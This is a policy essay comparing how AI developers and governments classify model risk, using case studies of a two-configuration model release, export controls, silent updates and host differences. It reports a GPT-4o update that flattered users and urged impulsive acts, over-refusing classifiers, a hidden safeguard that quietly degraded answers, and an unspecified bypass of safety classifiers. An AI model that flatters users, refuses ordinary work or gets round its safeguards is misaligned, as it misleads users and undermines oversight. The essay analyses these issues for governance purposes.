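Microsoft and OpenAI both have a risk level called Critical, but they define it differently. According to METR, a model is Critical at Microsoft if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and use a known CBRN weapon. At OpenAI, a model that helps a novice make a known biological threat is High. It is Critical only if it helps an expert make a dangerous new threat or can do all the work itself. A model that was very good at guiding amateurs through a known process could therefore be Critical at Microsoft and High at OpenAI.

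Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which suggests a comparison with everything now available, including rival models.

Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools, 25 percent with AI models already on the market, and 30 percent with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, but only 5 over a baseline that includes the models already on the market. As models improve, the second baseline makes each new release look less dangerous, even if novices keep getting better results.

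Companies also disagree on how precise the levels should be. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible and the science is young. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some still lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes the final decision.

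The policies can be compared without treating their levels as equivalent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Such an assessment can show which company manages risk more carefully, but not which company's "High" model is more dangerous.

### How Anthropic changed what a threshold requires

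Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

If a model had reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to stop in January, but in March it could have continued if a rival was close behind. Because the outcome could differ for the same model with the same test results, anyone comparing two Anthropic classifications needs to know which version of the policy applied.

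Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. Version 3.0 of its policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A related OpenAI clause lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

The argument has some merit, but it makes the commitment much weaker. Outsiders can't easily tell who has a significant lead, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to believe its rivals are close. The pledge to pause would also have mattered most in a close race. The Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, but urged the company to reverse changes made in version 3.0.

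### Tiers based on expected harm

The memo by Caputo and colleagues came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They found the companies' approaches "divergent and sometimes incompatible" and wanted a common standard based on expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set how likely or severe an outcome may be before it becomes unacceptable.

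A risk tier would combine likelihood and severity. In the memo's example, a society might accept an 85 percent chance of a minor harm and a 1 percent chance of a serious one, but reject chances of 95 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Each tier would have its own safeguards. A developer that can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level should not deploy the system.

Safeguards can move a system into a lower tier under this proposal. If a model creates a 2 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost $5 billion, the expected damage is $100 million a year. A filter that stops nine out of ten such attacks would reduce that to $10 million. With a boundary at $50 million, adding the filter would move the product down a tier and removing it would move it back up, even though the weights stayed the same. The European Commission's approach, by contrast, ignores safeguards when first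 classifying a model.

Caputo and colleagues would classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before pre-training and continuing after deployment. This is a clear improvement on a single test before release. But the risk depends on who uses the model and how well potential victims defend themselves. If hospitals replaced their outdated software, the expected damage would fall without any change to the model. Updating the tier to reflect this would make it more accurate, but a buyer might find it harder to understand why it had changed.

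The experts thought cybersecurity was a good place to start. Organisations already report attacks, and minor harm will probably appear before major harm because weak systems are easier to break into. Reliable numbers are much harder to find for loss of control, where a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. For such risks, the memo recommends agreeing on a set of scenarios and using partial versions of them to mark the lower tiers. Where scenarios can't be used either, it recommends basing the tiers on capability.

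A common scale would also help governments add up the risk from several developers. If ten developers each accept a 1 percent chance of the same kind of disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 percent. According to the memo, the acceptable total is a political choice, which developers currently make by default because regulators haven't intervened.

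### Three tiers of access

A different proposal sorts models by who should be allowed to use them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe three tiers:

- Tier 1, for learning, has deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously or download.
- Tier 2, for research and development, has stronger models, with registration and monitoring that tighten as ability rises.
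- Tier 3 has models at or near the frontier, which only approved organisations may use and nobody may download.

The assessment covers a model's capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose together with evidence of its safety. The highest of the four results determines the tier, so a developer can't put a powerful model in Tier 1 by calling it a tutor. Training compute can raise a model's tier but cannot lower it.

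The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 move a system towards Tier 3 even if its other abilities are modest. A model can therefore need a higher tier without any change to its weights, as a chatbot would if a firm put it inside software that let it send emails and spend money for days without supervision.

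A developer that hosts a model can enforce such a change in tier, but nobody can do so for every downloaded copy. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of an open-weight model doesn't apply to its modified versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Similar attacks work through a company's fine-tuning API, but the company can detect them and withdraw access.

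The proposal accepts this loss of control for weak models but not for the strongest. That is reasonable, but "at or near the frontier" is a poor measure of danger. If the best models improve quickly, last year's Tier 3 model may no longer be near the frontier, even though it still has the capabilities that justified restricting it. Fixed capability thresholds would avoid this problem. Under the proposal, an independent body would set the criteria and certify the tiers, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. It would also have to decide when a certificate expires.

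### A hazard scale modelled on pathogens and nuclear material

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, would give the task to the federal government. It names no lawmaker or other author. Under the proposal, NIST, the federal standards agency, would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to set safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

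Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. They would check the safeguards during development and assess whether each model was adequately protected against theft and misuse. Defence contractors would also have to disclose known risks and could face civil liability for knowingly hiding serious ones.

The proposal compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear material, for which the government already sets safeguards. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola, which require special buildings and often pressurised suits. A laboratory that receives a known strain can rely on earlier research into how it spreads and how deadly it is.

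AI models are much less stable than pathogens. A frozen pathogen sample stays much the same from month to month, although pathogens can mutate and scientists can alter them. A developer can retrain a model in a day, connect it to new tools or remove a filter, so a hazard level assigned by a government could soon be out of date. Anyone with the weights can also modify and copy a model cheaply, without the laboratory that dangerous biological work usually requires.

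Biosafety levels are still a useful precedent, because they depend on the kind of work being done as well as the pathogen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories could do routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. Weakened vaccine strains can also need fewer precautions than the original pathogen. An AI scale could likewise set different levels for training a model, using it inside the company, offering it with filters and publishing its weights. This would suit companies such as Anthropic, which has offered one model with two sets of safeguards.

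The nuclear comparison is more directly about change. The Energy Department's hazard categories depend largely on the kind and quantity of radioactive material in a facility. Bringing in more material may move the facility into a higher category, and the operator can work this out from its inventory. AI has no equally good measure, since training compute doesn't reflect changes such as the removal of a filter.

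The comparisons to laboratories and nuclear facilities work best before a model's release, when a developer protects the weights on its own servers much as those facilities keep dangerous material away from the public. A commercial model may have millions of users, so its safeguards must work even when some of them try to get around them. The government would need separate rules for those safeguards, and an open-weight model's hazard level would have to be set on the assumption that some users will remove them.

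*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* doesn't specify when a model must be classified again. Embedded examiners might notice an important change, but they would need a rule for when the old level no longer applies. Senator Maria Cantwell's separate proposal from October comes closer to providing one. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, she wants NIST to develop risk-based standards, with continuous testing by government and independent experts. Her proposal may now get more attention, since the Democrats' victory in the Senate could make her chair of the Commerce Committee again.

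Politicians and companies also disagree about what should happen at the top of a scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He would also let the government block unsafe models. OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. A permanent limit would be easier to understand than a moving one, but regulators would still need a test for when a model had reached it.

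Six months is a short time to create a common scale. The federal government finished its classified cyber framework faster, but that framework covers only one kind of danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that another federal proposal relied on evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist, and that the work would likely take several years. Agencies could probably publish provisional levels for cyberattacks within six months and label the levels for loss of control as experimental.

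A hazard level would also be more useful if it stated how strong the evidence for it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "AI Assurance Levels", a shared scale for what an audit can and cannot establish. A buyer should have less confidence in a model's hazard level if the auditor saw only the company's published results than if the auditor tested the model and examined internal records. The assurance level could also fall after an important update, until someone checked the new version.

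## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with the same weights. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says they have different names because their safeguards differ.

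Over the next three weeks, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards twice. The US government restricted both products, let one partly return, and then lifted the restrictions on both. Anthropic reported no change to the weights during that time.

### How the two products differed

Fable 5's extra safeguards are classifiers, filters that stop the main model from answering some requests. According to the launch post, they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the user sees a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and gives a reason, and customers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Anthropic said the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5.

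On tests of exploiting software flaws, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed the work to that model. The classifiers also caught many harmless questions. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

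Anthropic rated the dangers of the model without these safeguards. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and gave this as a reason for adding new biology classifiers to Fable 5, the public product.

Anthropic also planned a third configuration for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber ones. It called this configuration Fable 5 in one paragraph of the launch post and Mythos 5 in another. The inconsistency is minor, but two names are too few to distinguish the eight configurations possible when a developer can switch three classifiers on or off separately.

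### The hidden restriction on AI development

The system card described a fourth safeguard that the launch post left out. If a user asked for help developing frontier language models, such as help with the systems used to train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The user would get no notice, and Opus 4.8 would not take over. Anthropic has since rewritten that part of the card, but the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original wording.

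Anthropic named three possible methods: altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains a small number of weights). Fine-tuning would have made it harder to distinguish a safeguard change from a modification. A user whose request triggered it would have received answers from slightly different weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not have been quite the same model for that user.

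The company said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban does little to stop developers who are willing to break it.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model sooner and with few false alarms. The essay adds that many automated attacks on safeguards use each visible block as feedback for the next attempt, and a slightly worse answer provides much less feedback. But its author asks why Anthropic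 didn't use the same method against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent. The launch post and system card don't answer that question.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, around 30 percent of their traffic would have been affected. They were probably heavier users, which would lower the share, but it would still have been far above 0.03 percent.

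Nobody could check whether a bad answer was deliberate, so many more people had reason to worry. The essay's author asked friends who work on AI safety, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the restriction, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Users also couldn't report false alarms they never saw, so Anthropic would have lost a useful source of corrections. It could also have widened the restriction without anyone outside noticing. According to Understanding AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, found it "shockingly hostile".

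Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. It kept the restriction but promised that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. The change probably meant more false alarms. One reader, for example, commented under the essay that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published paper. The reader added that the work was so good that only the notice revealed the switch.

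This seems the right result. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though not prominently. But a general warning that some answers may be worse doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly that promises about how a company trains a model don't guarantee how the model behaves once the company can alter it in use. Forethought wants companies to take guarantees about the model they serve to users as seriously as their published descriptions of how it should behave.

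The system card's changelog for 11 June records the replacement in some detail, including the removal of a footnote about the alignment of models under the old safeguard. Recording the change is better than silently editing the document, but a customer who reads only the current description won't learn what the earlier safeguard did.

### What outside testers were measuring

Even the visible switches complicated independent testing of models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the product customers received, which included answers from Opus 4.8.

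Vals AI, a testing company, published scores for Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8's answers included and with every refusal counted as a failure. On its overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14 and 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about two in five of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on that test.

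Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index of ten tests. The score included answers from Opus 4.8, which replaced Fable 5 on about 8 percent of the tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards sometimes switched models partway through a task. The pass rate was 22.8 percent for tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6 percent for tasks the safeguards diverted. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded these switches in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the log to find out which model had done the work.

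Both ways of scoring are valid. A laboratory that wants help with biology should look at the score for the whole product, while a regulator worried about stolen weights needs the score for the model without its classifiers. Anyone who publishes a score should state which configuration was tested and when, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Under the original plan for AI-development requests, testers could not have told the two kinds of answer apart, even with the logs.

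A different safeguard prevented some tests. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days so it could investigate attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it didn't want to hand over its secret questions.

### The export-control order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic on the evening of 12 June, three days after the launch. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or elsewhere. To comply, Anthropic switched off both products for everyone, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according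 to its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. In the later post, Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and that the technique gave no access to the abilities that distinguish Mythos 5. In June it had argued that recalling models over such narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's account, which was that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

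Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had given outsiders little evidence to check the company's account against. But according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the order is hard to justify by the weakness alone.

The legal reasons didn't explain much either. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order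 and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes two departures from earlier practice. If the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time the department had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to its weights or source code. The department also treated sending prompts to a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies for years that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

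The order named both products, even though the reported weakness concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 users already had access without the cyber classifiers, so they had no need to bypass them. Including Mythos 5 makes sense if officials were worried about the underlying model, but then it is unclear why they needed the Amazon report to act.

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios notes that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

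Lutnick lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. According to DW, Lutnick said he had acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless programming requests.

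The government never explained how strong the safeguards had to be before it would lift the controls, or what kind of weakness would bring them back. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish a technical definition of the models that concern it. Without one, other developers can't tell whether the order was issued because of this model's abilities, its safeguards or how Anthropic handled a complaint.

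Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to report significant weaknesses quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a scale for judging such weaknesses. The scale would be based on how much ability a weakness unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would have been useful in June, when the company and the government apparently disagreed about these points.

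### Weights or configurations

If tiers are based on weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong in the same tier. This is the right way to decide how well a developer must guard a model, because a thief would get the same file from either product. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A tier based on weights is also stable, since it changes only when the developer trains the model further.

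A tier shared by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a poor guide to what a customer can do with either. Fable 5 would be labeled as a model that can outperform almost any human expert at breaking into software, although its users get Opus 4.8 on most such tasks. A regulator that restricted access by tier would have to either keep Fable 5 from the public or let everyone use Mythos 5, and neither is sensible.

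Classifying configurations avoids this, but every safeguard change may then move a model to a different tier. Suppose that a model without safeguards completes 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks and the model that replaces it completes 20 percent. If the classifiers catch 95 percent of the tasks, the product's average is:

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 23 percent

If the developer loosens the classifiers to reduce false alarms and they then catch only 70 percent, the average rises to 38 percent. If the tier boundary is 30 percent, the product moves up a tier even though its weights haven't changed.

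An average score also overstates how well the safeguards work against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the classifiers, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Testing a configuration therefore requires people who try to defeat its safeguards, and who try again after important changes.

Some changes would be easy to overlook. In its apps, Anthropic sends Fable 5's flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, so a new Opus release can change how well Fable 5 handles cybersecurity questions even if Anthropic doesn't change Fable 5. A newly discovered weakness can also make a configuration more dangerous when the developer has changed nothing. In June, the government seems to have believed that roughly this had happened.

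Two labels would be better. One would apply to the weights and determine how the developer must protect them, test them and control their use inside the company. The other would apply to each configuration and determine who may use it. The developer would have to reassess the second label after loosening a safeguard, changing the replacement model, opening access to a much larger group or learning of a serious weakness. Tightening a filter would normally require only a notice to customers, because the product might no longer do something they rely on.

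This would take more work than assigning a single tier, and developers and regulators would still disagree about which weaknesses are serious. But it would have made the June dispute easier to follow. The weights label would have stayed the same from 9 June to 1 July, and the argument would have been about whether the Amazon report justified a higher label for Fable 5.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem under a single name. OpenAI rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of selected testers can use its full abilities. OpenAI has also said it plans to widen access and offer less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme. A company that buys ordinary access can't tell from the Astra name or the Critical rating which requests the product will refuse.

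Anthropic's two names are clearer on this point, and the company kept them for the next version. Another Anthropic *System Card* (2026), from 1 September, again describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. But the names don't show that the weights are the same, and they don't change when the safeguards do. The Fable 5 that returned on 1 July had a new cyber classifier and a visible limit on AI-development requests, but developers still requested it as "claude-fable-5".

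## What a model's name leaves out: updates, hosts and undisclosed base models

Customers usually identify a model only by its name. They look up the test scores and risk rating for that name and assume both apply to the product they are buying. But a developer can update a model without renaming it, and companies that host the same open-weight model may run it differently. A firm can also put a new name on a model it built from someone else's weights.

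### Snapshots, moving names and retirement notices

Developers that sell access to models through an API often offer two kinds of name. A snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one dated version. A moving name, such as plain gpt-4o, refers to whichever version the developer currently recommends. A company that requests the moving name gets improvements automatically, but its software may start to behave differently without anyone there changing it. Requesting a snapshot avoids this until the developer retires that version. People who use a chat app usually can't choose a snapshot.

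A retirement notice gives the date when a snapshot will stop working and usually recommends a replacement, but it doesn't describe how the replacement differs. Suppose a developer gives 60 days' notice, and a hospital needs 90 days to check that the replacement summarises patient records correctly. The hospital must either switch before it has finished checking or do without the product for a month.

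Snapshots seem to keep the weights stable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored gpt-4o-2024-08-06 at OpenAI from June to December 2025 and detected no change. Over the same months, they detected a change in the model that Microsoft's Azure service listed only as gpt-4o.

The instructions and filters used with a model can change even when its weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 when users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

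### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

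The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users had therefore talked to three configurations that were all called GPT-4o: the old model, the new one, and the new one with altered instructions.

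OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each was a modification because it involved further training. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

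The update did well in standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The update probably would not have changed a tier based on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. But near the end of the same post, it promised only to try to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. That weaker promise leaves OpenAI to judge which changes matter, and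 it had just misjudged this update. Neither promise mentions customers who use the models through the API.

### Filters that change after release

Users noticed the flattery quickly because it affected so many conversations. A change to a filter may affect only one subject, so most customers would never see it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, looks for such changes with a benchmark called BioTIER. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 542 prompts, which 15 experts with doctorates wrote by hand. Models should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, such as requests for help evading checks on DNA orders. They should answer the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and general questions about riskier subjects such as bioweapons. A model gets one score for refusing the first group and another for answering the second.

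The researchers gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. A few weeks later, they repeated the test on four of the models and found large differences in three.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

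Scores for answering harmless prompts changed by only about two points. In May, Gemini refused the dangerous requests in its own answers, but in July nearly all the refusals came from blocks in Google's API. This suggests Google added or tightened a filter rather than retraining the model.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and the largest recent change in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) is in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model answered 37.3 percent of the harmless prompts (about 54) on 29 October 2026 and 56.7 percent (about 82) on 5 November. It still refused around 99 percent of the dangerous ones. Even after the change it was unusually cautious, since none of the 52 models in the original study scored below 76.3 percent on the harmless prompts.

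Chance is unlikely to explain the rise of 19.4 percentage points. Even if each of the 144 prompts counted as a single independent observation, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.8 points. Using the same prompts both times makes the comparison even more reliable.

SecureBio traces the rise to a change in how often Anthropic's API blocked requests, so Anthropic had apparently loosened a filter. SecureBio cites no announcement of this change, but it quotes a general statement from Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 that the company had kept reducing false alarms from its classifiers since releasing Fable 5.1. That fits the result, but the statement gives no date and doesn't mention Opus 5.5, and the card was published on 9 November, four days after SecureBio measured the higher score.

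Biology teachers and students probably welcomed the change. But a researcher who had found Opus 5.5 useless for virology in October would have had no reason to try it again in November. The blocks were at least visible to users, unlike the lower-quality answers Anthropic had originally planned for some requests to Fable 5.

Grok 4.7 changed in a more worrying direction. Its score for refusing dangerous prompts fell from 88.5 percent in early October to about 80 percent a month later, again because of a change in API-level blocks. A regulator who relied on each model's release documents would have missed both changes.

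### When two results are too few to compare

Test results can also differ when a model's ability hasn't changed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a network range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. The older checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10.

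The success rate doubled, but ten runs each are too few to establish a difference. Fisher's exact test shows why. There were nine successes in 20 runs. If the two checkpoints were equally good, those nine would be spread between them by luck, like nine red cards in a shuffled pack of 20 dealt into two hands of ten. The older checkpoint would get three or fewer successes 18.5 percent of the time. The newer one would do equally badly another 18.5 percent of the time, so a gap at least this large in either direction has a probability of 37 percent:

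p = 2 × 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Nine successes can be placed among 20 runs in 167,960 ways, and in 31,060 of those the older checkpoint has three or fewer successes.

Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05. If the older checkpoint succeeded three times, the newer one would have to succeed at least nine times to meet that threshold, because eight successes would give a p-value of about 0.07. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 percent, testers would need more than 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

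The result doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally capable either. The data are consistent with a doubling of the true success rate, which would matter a great deal to anyone defending a network. A developer deciding whether a new checkpoint needs a full risk assessment should therefore settle before the test what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

### Why the same weights behave differently on different hosts

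Companies can run the same published weights in different ways. Many users of open-weight models rely on hosts, companies that run the model on their own servers and sell access. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the largest models need expensive hardware, even when anyone can download the weights.

Hosts can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four bits, so it fits on fewer chips. But four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the weights have to be rounded. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token. Often this has no visible effect, but sometimes the model picks a different word and continues its answer from there.

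Serving software can also change a model's behaviour. It uses a chat template to put each conversation in the format used during training, and it sets the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. It may also cut off a long document or mishandle stored results that the model reuses from earlier calculations.

Users of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, kept reporting odd benchmark scores. In many cases the cause was a wrong temperature or a similar setting. Moonshot then compared its own API with other hosts' APIs and found widespread differences, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The company published a set of tests for hosts, which takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight chips each. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people to use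 copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* records a November 2025 test in which K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls (requests to use other software, such as a search engine) on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 on that of another host, Fireworks. All the calls at Fireworks were valid, but the model made 13 percent fewer of them. Moonshot sells access to its own models and so benefits from doubts about other hosts, but it publishes the tests, so those hosts can check the results.

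Hosts also differ in ways that have little to do with the quality of each answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service they run. They found 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3.1. Listed prices tended to stay near the official one, but speed, error handling and maximum conversation length varied much more. A contract that one host can process in full may be too long for another. The researchers calculated that choosing among hosts, instead of going directly to the developer, could cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8 percent and make DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90 percent faster on average. They didn't test whether the answers were equally good, so the cheaper or faster service might also have been worse.

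### A statistical test for hosts

A customer who gets a different answer from each of two hosts can't conclude that they run different models, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that allows for this. They collected many answers to the same prompts from a host and from a reference copy of the published weights. They then measured whether answers from the same source resembled each other more than answers from different sources did:

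distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the host − 2 × similarity between them

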